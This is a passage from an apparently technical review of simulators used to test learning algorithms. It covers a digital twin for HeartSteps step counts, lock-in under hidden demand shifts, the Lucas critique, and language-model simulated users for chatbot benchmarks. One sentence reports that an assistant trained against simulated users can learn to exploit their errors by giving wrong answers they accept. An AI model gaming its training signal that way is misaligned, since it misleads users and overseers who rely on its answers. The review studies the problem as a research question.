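The second step is to fine-tune the network on data from earlier trials of the same intervention, in this case from the 113 people in Seattle. The team added a component for the effect of suggestions and retrained only 1.6 per cent of the network's 83 million parameters, because 113 people provide too little data to retrain them all.

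A model that generates a whole week at once could let Friday's suggestion change Tuesday's step count. On Tuesday, a learning algorithm has not yet chosen Friday's suggestion, so the team built the network to pass information only forward in time. At each decision, the simulator keeps the hours generated so far, takes the algorithm's suggestion and regenerates the rest of the week.

The third step, calibration, uses no data from the coming trial. A scientist who knows only the location and the entry criteria forecasts how the new participants' steps will be spread over the day. In the test, the language model GPT-5.4-mini stood in for the scientist. It first described the expected differences in words and then estimated the share of the day's steps in each hour. The team took the median of eight such forecasts and scaled it to the daily total from the earlier trials, because the model had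 underestimated totals.

The simulator then favours weeks that fit the forecast. If p(s) is the probability of generating the week s, the calibrated probability is

p̃(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(γ Σₕ vₕsₕ)

Here sₕ is the activity in hour h, vₕ is the forecast average for that hour minus the simulator's current average, and γ sets how far to trust the forecast. For a single hour with a normal distribution, mean m and variance 1, the formula gives

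exp(−(s − m)²/2) · exp(γvs) ∝ exp(−(s − m − γv)²/2)

The mean therefore moves by γv and the spread stays the same. Real step counts are not normal, so this holds only approximately.

### How closely it matched the later trial

To measure realism, Xu and colleagues treated each day as a list of 24 hourly step counts on a logarithmic scale. They paired every simulated day with a different real day, choosing pairs to minimize the average distance. When real days from version 4 are compared with the trial's own data in the same way, the average distance is 8.30, because no two days are alike. At that distance, the counts for a typical hour differ by a factor of about five. The best score a simulator can achieve is therefore roughly 8.30.

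The table gives the results for version 4. The last two columns are heterogeneity ratios, for which 1 is ideal.

| Source of the days | Daily-profile distance | Ratio for hour-to-hour correlation | Ratio for length of active spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data, version 4 | 8.30 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Twin with all three steps | 8.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Twin without calibration | 8.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Twin with pre-training only | 9.60 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
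| Nearest neighbours | 8.62 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Linear model | 10.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Per-state rejection sampling | 10.81 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Real data, versions 2 and 3 | 9.24 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The complete twin was almost as close to the new trial as real data from that trial, and much closer than rejection sampling or the linear model. Nearest neighbours came within about 1.5 standard errors of the twin on this measure, but reproduced the correlation between successive hours poorly.

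Most of the twin's success came from fine-tuning, which reduced the distance from 9.60 to 8.43. Calibration reduced it by another 0.09, about half a standard error. Calibration also made the active spells more realistic, but calibrating to the forecast did not improve the hourly averages. The forecast had missed the morning peak, one of the main differences between the two populations. The hourly averages were off by a mean of 49 steps without calibration, 53 with calibration to the forecast, and 48 with calibration to the true averages.

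Simply adding the missing steps to each simulated hour worked worse. Given the true hourly averages, this raised the daily-profile distance from 8.43 to 9.96. It added steps to nights that had almost none, which turned sleep into long spells of activity.

The twin had no such advantage in the replay of versions 2 and 3, when only the All of Us data were available. The daily routines of the All of Us participants already resembled those of the Seattle patients. The distance from the real days was 9.65 for rejection sampling from All of Us and 10.22 for the calibrated twin, compared with 7.93 for real data. The twin's result may overstate its accuracy, because the team used a version from partway through pre-training that worked better for HeartSteps participants, a choice nobody could make before the trial. Xu and colleagues recommend resampling if the next population resembles the last one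 and only the overall distribution of activity matters. A team has to judge the resemblance from the trial's protocol, since it cannot calculate these distances until the new data arrive.

### Simulated people who are too alike

The heterogeneity ratio compares how much people differ from one another in the simulator and in reality. For any statistic that describes one person, it is

ratio = standard deviation across simulated people / standard deviation across real people

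One of the two statistics is the correlation between a person's steps in one hour and in the next six. The other is the average length of the person's active spells, meaning consecutive hours with at least 100 steps.

All the simulators made users too alike. The ratios of simulated to real between-user standard deviation were 0.28 and 0.31 for the complete twin and ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 for the three simpler simulators. Squaring these ratios shows that the twin reproduced 8 to 10 per cent of the real between-user variance, and the others less than 2 per cent.

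The simpler simulators had little chance of doing better because they use one rule for everyone, while the twin at least has the survey. In version 4, the twin correctly predicted which group walked more in all six of the team's comparisons, by gender, age, employment, education, stress and children at home. For stress, it also correctly predicted the size of the difference, about 1,400 steps a day.

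The fine-tuning data contained much of the variation between people, but the twin did not reproduce it. The real Seattle participants varied 0.95 times as much as those in California in one respect and 0.64 times as much in the other. Calibration cannot restore these differences, because it moves everyone towards the same hourly profile.

The Oralytics and ADAPT simulators preserve differences between users with a simple design that fits a model to each person or gives each person individual coefficients. Xu and colleagues also left this kind of simulator out of their comparison, so their results don't show that a diffusion model is necessary to preserve those differences.

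If a team used the twin to decide how much to pool across users, the simulated users would still be too similar, so a shared model of ordinary activity would fit them better than it would fit real people. The ratios don't measure whether people differ in how they respond to suggestions.

### The effect of a suggestion

To see what the twin had learned about suggestions, the team fine-tuned it on version 4 and simulated each participant's weeks twice, once with suggestions at the real rate of 2.7 per week and once with none. Suggestions lowered the weekly step total by 0.02 per cent on average, or 10 steps a week at about 7,500 steps a day. If every suggestion had led to an extra 100 steps, the total would have risen by 0.5 per cent.

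Xu and colleagues attribute this near-zero effect to the HeartSteps program, not to the simulator. They may be right, but their training method could also have hidden a real effect, because the twin's component for suggestions starts at an effect of exactly zero and they used a version from early in the fine-tuning. Estimating the effect directly from the randomised data would show which explanation is correct.

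If suggestions have no effect in a simulator, it is of little use for ranking algorithms that decide when to send them, because every algorithm gets about the same reward. Xu and colleagues propose that scientists who expect a stronger effect could add it through calibration. The effect would then be an assumption, as it was in Oralytics.

They also warn that the twin is not guaranteed to recover causal effects. HeartSteps randomised its suggestions, but its algorithm set the probabilities according to each person's situation. The network's estimate of a suggestion's effect can therefore include the effect of the situations in which suggestions were likely. Weighting the training data by the randomisation probabilities might correct this.

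The twin has not yet guided a real deployment, and the team did not use it to choose between learning algorithms even in the replay. The evidence so far is that the twin's simulated weeks resemble real ones after one large shift in one series of trials.

### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

Conditions can also change while a policy is in use. One can keep refitting the simulator with new data, but those data cover only the actions that the policy takes. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps ordering the same quantities and sells out. The shop doesn't learn whether it could have sold more.

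Suppose the simulator has a separate estimate for each order size. After N days with that order, the refitted estimate is

(n₀ × original estimate + total profit on those N days) / (n₀ + N)

where n₀ is the number of days of data that the original estimate counts for. For an order that the shop never places, N is zero and the original estimate stays in force, however much demand has grown. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in.

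A model with more structure can sometimes avoid this problem. Suppose customers want two items on a quiet day and six on a busy day, and the shop always orders four. It sells two on quiet days and four on busy ones, so if a share q of days is busy, average sales are 2 + 2q. If average sales rise from 3 to 3.6, q has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. An order of six would then sell 5.2 items on average, up from 4 before the change, and the shop can work this out without placing that order.

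The method fails if there are also medium days with a demand for four items. A shop that stocks four sells four on both medium and busy days, so its sales cannot be used to work out how many busy days there are. Parikh and colleagues give the general condition under which the outcomes of the current policy are enough to identify the mix. It requires that the response to each kind of demand is known and has not changed.

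### How fast the loss can grow

Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss from a hidden change can grow with the square of time. In their example, an operator has two actions and is using the first, whose payoff never changes. The second starts out worse by Δ₀ but improves by D each period the operator uses the first, so the two are equally good after T₀ = Δ₀/D periods.

Suppose the system runs for L periods and the operator switches at period s. From then on, the second action is better by D(s − T₀) in each of the remaining L − s periods, so the total gain is

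D(s − T₀)(L − s)

This is largest if the operator switches halfway between T₀ and L, which gives

D((L − T₀)/2)²

For instance, suppose a large order at first earns 5 euros a day less than a small one, and this difference shifts in its favor by 0.1 euros a day. The two orders earn the same after 50 days. Over 150 days, the shop could gain up to 250 euros by switching on day 100. Over 250 days, it could gain up to 1,000 euros by switching on day 150. Doubling the time after the crossing point quadruples the loss from never switching. Refitting the simulator every day doesn't help, because the profit on small orders stays the same and doesn't reveal the change.

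### Four ways to collect data

The operator has four options, which differ in how much loss they allow for the sake of information.

| Strategy | How it works | Limit on the expected loss from trying other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Keep the original policy and never refit | Zero |
| Adapt | Refit using outcomes of the current policy | Zero |
| Experiment | Randomise actions for a sample of units over a fixed period | Set in advance |
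| Explore | Try other actions on any unit at any time | None |

The operator uses the latest version of the simulator to calculate the loss limit for experiments, so the real loss can exceed the limit if that version is wrong.

If the simulator is right and nothing has changed, no strategy can beat doing nothing. Every trial of another action then risks a loss, but the operator cannot detect a hidden change without such trials. Parikh and colleagues give a lower bound on the average loss from testing for a change. Suppose each trial of a worse action causes a loss of at least c. If a test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects a real change 80 per cent of the time, its average loss when nothing has changed is at least (0.80 − 0.05)c = 0.75c. When outcomes are noisy, one trial is rarely enough, and the actual loss is much higher.

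### The vending-machine results

To compare the strategies, Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones for 1,024 days. Demand shifted in two zones or in all nine, at five speeds. Ordering too much cost little if leftover goods stayed saleable for four more days, and a lot if they lasted only one more day and were more expensive to store and throw away.

When mistakes did little harm, keeping the original policy was almost as good as any alternative. It already stocked the machines nearly full, so it lost little when demand rose. The best alternative gained less than 1 per cent if two zones changed and at most 4 per cent if all nine did.

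The next table shows the percentage gain or loss compared with doing nothing when mistakes are expensive. The first two rows are medians over the five speeds for rises in demand that were undetectable from the current orders. The last row is for one of the simulations without a change. Thompson sampling and UCB are the two exploring strategies.

| What changed | Adapt | Experiment | Thompson sampling | UCB |
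|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in all nine zones | +51 | +72 | +50 | +35 |
| Demand in two zones | +16 | +11 | −42 | −5 |
| Nothing | +1 | −1 | −95 | −26 |

Experiments helped most when all the zones changed. Their lead over adapting was largest at moderate speeds of change, where the refitted model lagged behind demand. Thompson sampling did best when demand changed slowest. When only two zones changed, current sales were already enough to identify the right orders, and experiments only added cost.

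Doing nothing was clearly best in 6 of the 25 versions with expensive mistakes and changes centred on two zones. In some of these, demand fell in one zone, and because the refitting procedure shared data between neighbours, machines in unaffected zones received smaller orders than they should have. In the slowest of these cases, adapting was 1 to 3 per cent worse than doing nothing, but 1 to 6 per cent better when the team turned sharing off.

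The figures for the exploring strategies are probably too pessimistic. Parikh and colleagues chose the experiments' settings separately for each combination of small or large losses from mistakes and narrow or broad changes, but they gave each exploring strategy one group of settings for all four combinations. They chose UCB's main settings where mistakes caused small losses. A more cautious version might have lost much less when nothing had changed.

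Even so, unlimited exploration is risky when losses can end the operation. One version had 27 machines and a daily fee of 90 per cent of the usual profit. When few machines changed, UCB went bankrupt in 86 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for doing nothing, 12 per cent for experiments and 7 per cent for adapting. In a health app, the closest equivalent to bankruptcy is a user deleting the app after too many unhelpful messages.

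The advantage of experiments also depends on scale and on how long a change lasts. Most of the results use expected rather than random sales. With random sales for 27 machines, an earlier version of the experiment beat adapting by only 0.8 to 4.5 per cent, because chance variation sometimes freed the adapting strategy from lock-in. In another test with 27 machines, the lead fell from 25 per cent to 2 per cent when demand reversed every 256 days.

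The simulator was mainly useful for showing whether a test was worth running and what it would cost. It did not help in choosing among possible tests. When all zones changed, tests picked at random from the same list gave a median gain of 73 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the tests the simulator ranked highest.

The limits on Oralytics' probabilities prevent lock-in only for its two actions. Its data would not show a change in the effect of something it never tries, such as a message at lunchtime.

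### When people respond to the policy itself

Parikh and colleagues assume that the mix of demand can change but that each kind of demand keeps responding to orders in the same way. But people who notice a new policy may change how they respond. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the statistical models then used to compare government policies. He argued that simulations with these models could give "no useful information" about what a different policy would do, even if the models forecast the next few months well.

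The reason is that people base their decisions partly on what they expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else. One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, the steady income they expect in the long run. Their current income also includes temporary gains and losses. An economist who relates spending to current income will find a slope of

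k × Var(permanent income) / (Var(permanent income) + Var(temporary income))

If k is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.45. If a new policy then cuts the variance of temporary swings to a quarter of its previous value, the slope rises to 0.72, even though people's preferences haven't changed. A simulator that still used 0.45 would underestimate how much spending changes with income.

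Lucas also explained why good short-term forecasts are weak evidence that a model can compare policies. Forecasters kept refitting their models and correcting them for recent errors, which helps when a relationship drifts. If a parameter changes by a random amount with variance σ² each quarter, the variance of its future value is σ² one quarter ahead but nσ² n quarters ahead. For the same reason, accurate predictions of tomorrow's brushing don't show that a simulator can compare two policies over ten weeks.

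Reminders could change behaviour in a similar way. A user who can count on a message every evening may stop trying to remember to brush, and would then brush less on evenings without one. A micro-randomised trial measures the effect of a message on people used to that trial's mix of messages and silence. The effect may differ under a policy that almost always sends a message, and randomisation alone cannot show whether it does.

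*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) extends the argument to simulators that use machine learning. DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models derive an economy's behaviour from people's preferences and the available technology, which the paper assumes do not depend on policy. To simulate a new policy, an economist keeps those parts and replaces the policy rule. A black-box model learns only the combined result under the old rule, and in the paper's tests such models failed when the rule changed. The structured approach still requires the economist to work out how people who look ahead will change their decisions under the new rule. For health apps, the nearest equivalents are models of how people get used to messages and recover from them. Xu and colleagues caution that real activity data may not follow the form these models assume.

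Economists disagree about how much the problem matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that it had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual test cannot detect the problem in small samples, so a failure to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent.

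A simulator may be more reliable when the policy changes only slightly. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that past estimates can remain valid after a modest policy change, because the public takes a long time to notice it. By that reasoning, data from the first HeartSteps trial, which sent suggestions with probability 0.6, are a better guide to a policy that sends them half the time than to one that always sends them. But people who get messages from an app every day may notice a change much sooner than the public notices a change in interest-rate policy.

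## Checking simulated recommender and chatbot users against real people

Companies with recommender systems or chatbots can often check a simulator's accuracy within days, rather than the months a health trial takes, by running the same system with simulated and real users. Most published tests involve fixed policies, not learning algorithms, but several of the errors are the same as in Oralytics.

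### How logged ratings become simulated users

A log of ratings can be arranged as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. In one data set from Yahoo, 15,400 users gave about 300,000 ratings to 1,000 songs, which fills about 2 per cent of the table. To simulate how users would respond to songs they haven't rated, a team has to predict the missing ratings.

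Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, did this with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers:

predicted rating = p_u · q_i + a_u + b_i + c

The product of the user's list p_u and the item's list q_i is high when the item suits the user's taste. The other terms account for how generously the user rates (a_u), how well liked the item is in general (b_i), and the overall level of the ratings (c). A simulated user clicks on an item if its predicted rating is above 3 and the item has not come up before, and otherwise skips it.

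The ratings in a log are not a random sample, because the old recommender influences which items users see and users choose which of those to rate. In the Yahoo data, 24.6 per cent of the ratings users chose to give were five stars. When 5,400 users each rated ten random songs, the share was 2.6 per cent. If the ratings of random songs reflect users' real tastes, users were about 12 times as likely to rate a song they would give five stars as any other song.

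Suppose 20 out of 100 users would give a song five stars and the other 80 would give it one, so its true average is 1.8. If half of the 20 rate it but only a tenth of the 80 do, the log contains ten five-star ratings and eight one-star ratings, with an average of 3.2. A typical simulated user would then click on a song that four out of five real users dislike. The team can correct this by weighting each rating by one over its probability of appearing in the log, much as importance sampling does with actions. Each five-star rating then counts twice and each one-star rating counts ten times, which restores the average of 1.8. However, the team has to estimate these probabilities, and weighting can't help with an item that has no ratings.

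On the Yahoo data, the correction raised the share of correctly predicted clicks and skips from 76 to 89 per cent. But a simulator can score well on this measure by predicting mostly skips, because people would skip most random items. In an artificial data set by Huang and colleagues, the correction raised the share from 85.6 to 90.1 per cent. Only 8.8 per cent of the true ratings there were above 3 and so counted as clicks, which means a simulator that predicted only skips would have been right 91.2 per cent of the time.

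In a more useful test, the team trained one recommendation policy in the uncorrected simulator and one in the corrected simulator, then compared them in a third simulator built from the ratings of random items. The policy in the uncorrected simulator received more clicks throughout training. In the third simulator, it received fewer clicks in three of four comparisons on real data, and there was no clear difference in the fourth. Choosing the policy with more clicks during training would therefore have meant choosing the worse one in those three comparisons.

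When the log had little bias, the correction made policies slightly worse over ten recommendations, probably because large weights on a few low ratings add noise. None of these policies was tested with live users.

### Offline scores that favour the old recommender

Many researchers test recommenders without simulating users, by hiding the item that a real user chose next and checking whether the recommender ranks it near the top. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) reviewed papers from 2017 to 2022 on recommenders that use reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of items. Of the 24 papers with offline tests, 22 used this method.

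The method favours recommenders that agree with the old one. Suppose the old recommender always showed a certain group of users film X, and 30 per cent of them watched it. Film Y would have attracted 50 per cent, but the old recommender never showed it to them. A new recommender that puts Y first is marked wrong every time someone watched X, while a copy of the old recommender gets a perfect score.

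The test also ignores how one recommendation affects the user's response to later ones, which is the main reason to use reinforcement learning here. And it can miss a serious failure. A recommender that ranks a hugely overrated item first and the user's actual choice second still scores well, but a live user would see the overrated item.

*Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* cites several studies, published between 2014 and 2019, that found gaps between offline and live results. Offline estimates can also be accurate, as the replay estimates for Yahoo's front page were, but those relied on a log of articles shown to visitors at random.

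### Sim2Rec and the drivers of a ride-hailing service

*Sim2Rec* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) went from simulated users to a live test at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Each day, the company offers every driver a task with a bonus for completing it. The reward is the number of orders the driver completes, minus the cost of the bonus converted into orders. Drivers respond differently, partly because some cities have far more passengers than others.

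The team fitted 15 simulators, using data from different cities and different random starting points. Ordinary domain randomisation would train one policy to do reasonably well in all of them. Sim2Rec adds a neural network that summarises each driver's past responses together with the recent records of all drivers in the same city. The policy uses this summary when choosing the next task, so it can treat two drivers with similar profiles differently. It keeps adjusting to real drivers without further training.

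For the offline test, the team trained policies on 12 of the simulators and held back three. On those three, Sim2Rec scored between 0.470 and 0.483, while a policy trained without allowing for simulator errors scored 0.450, 0.241 and 0.027.

Testing on held-back simulators did not protect against errors that all the simulators shared. When Chen and colleagues raised and lowered the bonuses, some simulated drivers reacted implausibly, for example by completing more orders for less money. About 15 per cent of drivers belonged to the same implausible group in every simulator. The team therefore removed drivers who never responded positively to a higher bonus, and kept each driver's offers within the range of the previous 14 days. Without these safeguards, the trained policy seemed to raise orders by 8.1 per cent and cut costs by 10 per cent in a held-back simulator. With them, orders rose by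 2.0 per cent and costs by 0.9 per cent.

In a seven-day live test, Sim2Rec raised the average daily reward by 6.9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a policy trained by ordinary domain randomisation in the same simulators. The difference suggests that recognising different kinds of drivers was more useful than training on many simulators alone. However, the paper does not give the number of drivers or a margin of error, and a week is short for testing a system meant to keep drivers active in the long run.

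The results also give little evidence about whether the simulators could rank policies. The offline comparison on driver data left out the domain-randomised policy, so only Sim2Rec was tested both there and with real drivers. Sim2Rec did beat the domain-randomised policy in a separate artificial task, as it later did with real drivers.

### Language models as simulated users

A team can simulate a chatbot's users by giving a language model a role, such as a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, or by training a model on logged conversations to write the user's side.

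Prompting is easier, but most language models have been trained to be helpful assistants, and real users are often vague or careless. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They trained models to act as users, including one called UserLM-8b. In simulated conversations about coding and maths, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of 74.6 per cent with prompted users and 57.4 per cent with the trained ones. Only a test of the same assistant with real people would show which figure is closer to the truth.

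### The same assistant with people and with simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The team recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same agent with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

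The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. Most general-purpose models made the task easier when they played the customer, and the highest success rate with a simulated customer was 77.8 per cent. The rate with people is based on 495 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap.

The simulated customers were more polite and more uniform than people, and rarely gave a short answer.

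| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and customers' ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely simulated users match people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b, which was trained on logs, scored 62.0. It put almost twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four models built to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The team attributes this to the models' trouble following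 complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

A simulator that behaves more like people does not always give a more accurate success rate. The team divided the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap between the success rates with real and simulated customers at each level, and averaged the gaps. The average was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. It was 17.2 points for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 behaved more like people overall. A simulator with an unnatural style may be good enough if only the success rate matters.

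Simulated customers are less useful for judging how a conversation felt. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by more than half the scale. The benchmark's automatic check can't replace human ratings either, since people considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check and about 67 per cent of those that passed.

In a test on 50 tasks, describing real customers' habits in the prompt made some of the simulated users' habits more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

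### One simulated user for different groups of people

A single simulated customer can't match every group of people if the assistant serves some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. They compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and also recruited young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people.

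The team chose three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50 per cent. The last column gives the average gap between the simulated and the real success rate across the six levels.

| Group | Success rate with people | Average gap (percentage points) |
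|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after the team allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

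The design probably exaggerates the gaps. An agent that failed a task in all five simulated runs may still succeed at it occasionally. If the tasks' true success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the agent would succeed at such a task in about 14 per cent of new runs. Chance would produce an average gap of about 9 points even if simulated and real customers were identical. This may partly explain why, on the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time with Americans and 0 per cent with simulated customers. It cannot explain the difference between the dialects, because the team compared both groups with the same simulated runs.

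Changing the model that simulated the customer also changed the agent's success rate. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A team that tested one version of its agent with the older model and the next version with the newer one could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

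Simulated customers may also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 per cent of the simulated conversations but only 24 per cent of the real ones. Real conversations usually failed because of something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task or leaving out part of the request. A deployed agent has to cope with such customers, but developers who see only simulated failures would have less reason to work on this.

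### Labels that depend on the old assistant

Developers often want to test an assistant with a particular kind of user, such as someone who becomes frustrated. A common method is to label each logged conversation by how it went, then train a model to write the user's messages given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a simulator is biased because the label depends partly on what the assistant in the logged conversation did.

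In their example, half of all users make a request of type A and half make one of type B. The old assistant succeeds with every A and half of the Bs, or 75 per cent of all requests. Among successful conversations, the share of type A is therefore

0.5 × 1.0 / 0.75 = 2/3

A new, stricter assistant succeeds with half of the As and a tenth of the Bs, or 30 per cent overall. Now the share of type A among successful conversations should be

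0.5 × 0.5 / 0.30 = 5/6

If the developers ask the simulator for successful conversations with the new assistant, two thirds of its users will still make requests of type A. Even a perfect model of the logs would start from the wrong mix of requests. To correct the mix, the developers would have to weight each A by 1.25 and each B by 0.5. These weights have a variance of 0.125 and multiply from turn to turn, as in importance sampling. If the weights at every turn had at least this variance, the variance of their product after ten turns would be at least 1.125¹⁰ − 1, or about 2.2.

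Labels can also hide an improvement. Suppose one product leads to a purchase 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the old assistant recommended each equally often. Half of the logged conversations are then labelled "purchase". If the simulator draws a label in these proportions and then generates a conversation to match, half of its users will buy something even when a new assistant always recommends the better product, when the correct figure is 80 per cent.

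One remedy is to use only traits that the user had before the conversation, such as impatience. Another is to have the simulator write down the user's current mood and intentions at each turn, based only on the conversation so far. A third is to give the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so it can learn how users react to different styles.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the last two remedies on conversations between real people and shopping assistants with different styles. They trained simulators on nine assistants and tested them on four others. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message, the standard simulator wrote 25.4, and a simulator with both remedies wrote 11.8. In conversations of at least six turns, the standard simulator's total word count had 7.19 times the variance of the real conversations, compared with 1.07 times for the simulator with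 both remedies. The standard simulator thus varied too much, unlike the simulated HeartSteps participants, who varied too little.

The same four assistants can be used for a small test of ranking. The table shows how often users became frustrated. The last two columns are for simulators that update the user's mood according to a preset patience profile.

| Assistant | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
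|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Distracted enthusiast | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the label, about three quarters of users became frustrated whatever the assistant did, and the empathetic listener did worst. The low-patience profile ranked the four assistants in the same order as people did, and the average profile swapped only the two worst. But the rates for people have margins of 3 to 4 points, so the true order of the assistants among people is also uncertain.

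The remedies worked less well on WildChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations. The simulator that tracked the user's mood produced conversations of about the right length, with 4.8 turns compared with 4.3 for people and 7.4 for a simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations. But it refined its requests step by step in only 30 per cent of conversations, compared with 48 per cent for people. A simulator trained on the same logs without any labels did so in 32 per cent, and also came closer to the real share of highly detailed requests.

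### Training an assistant against a calibrated simulator

An assistant trained against simulated users can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for example by giving wrong answers that the simulated users accept. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the simulator on realistic conversations first, and justifies this with a version of the simulation lemma for dialogue.

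The team trained a small assistant, Gemma-3-4B, to edit documents and tutor students in maths. The editing score measures how closely the final document matches a reference text. The margins are standard deviations over three runs.

| How the assistant was trained | Editing score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| On fixed conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
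| With a prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| With a calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

The clearest result is that training against the prompted simulator left the assistant worse at editing than before. Training against the calibrated simulator did not cause this harm. The calibrated simulator's advantages over fixed conversations in editing and over the prompted simulator in maths are small compared with the variation between runs.

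The experiment does not show that calibration helps with real users. The paper refers to human conversations, but according to its appendix, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the users in the training conversations. The same model played the users in the final test and judged the maths answers. Wang and colleagues therefore taught one simulator to resemble another, and the assistant did better when the simulator in training resembled the one in the test.

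### Using people to check a simulated ranking

Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare many assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. Such a check should mainly test whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. Their own comparison with people couldn't test this, and neither could Seshadri and colleagues', because each study used only one assistant. The wrong assistant could win if, for example, simulated customers mainly help assistants that can't cope with vague requests.

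A quick pilot would provide too few conversations for this check. A team needs about 350 conversations with each assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent, though giving both assistants the same tasks can reduce this number. The participants should also include enough people from each group the assistant will serve to compare the assistants within that group, since an assistant that does better on average may still do worse for one group.

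## Deploying the chosen algorithm and learning from the result

If people brush their teeth less in a deployment than in the simulator, the simulator may have modelled them poorly, the software may not have run as designed, or the participants may have happened to brush less than usual for a few weeks. A team can tell these explanations apart only if it prepares before the first participant enrols. The Oralytics and HeartSteps trials show how much a team can learn after a deployment and how much poor records can limit that learning.

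### Safeguards to set beforehand

Limits on the action probabilities guarantee data on both actions. Suppose a message adds 6 seconds of brushing and the algorithm has learned this. With an upper limit of 0.75, it still withholds a quarter of the messages, which reduces brushing by an average of 1.5 seconds per decision. But the team can then estimate the effect of a message from the deployment itself and compare it with the simulated effect. Estimating the effect with the same precision takes a third more decisions at a probability of 0.75 than at a probability of 0.5, and 25 times as many at 0.99.

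Fallback rules determine what the app does when data go missing or a server fails. If the fallback is a coin flip, it also loses 1.5 seconds per decision in this example, but only while the fault lasts. Records of when the fallback was used show how often the real system differed from the simulated one. Ghosh and colleagues point out in their workflow for digital health that without such rules, staff improvise repairs that nobody can reconstruct later.

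Monitoring takes engineering time but doesn't reduce the reward. The team has to store every input, probability and update exactly as the algorithm used it. In one HeartSteps deployment, step counts sometimes arrived late and the system filled in estimates. The real counts later overwrote these estimates, so nobody can reconstruct those decisions. The MiWaves team found a bug that gave its algorithm the wrong time of day. It fixed the bug during the study and gave the corrected version a new number, so that analysts can trace each decision to the right code. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams also recomputed their algorithms' updates from stored data and checked them against the logs. This check can rule out many software faults before anyone blames the simulator.

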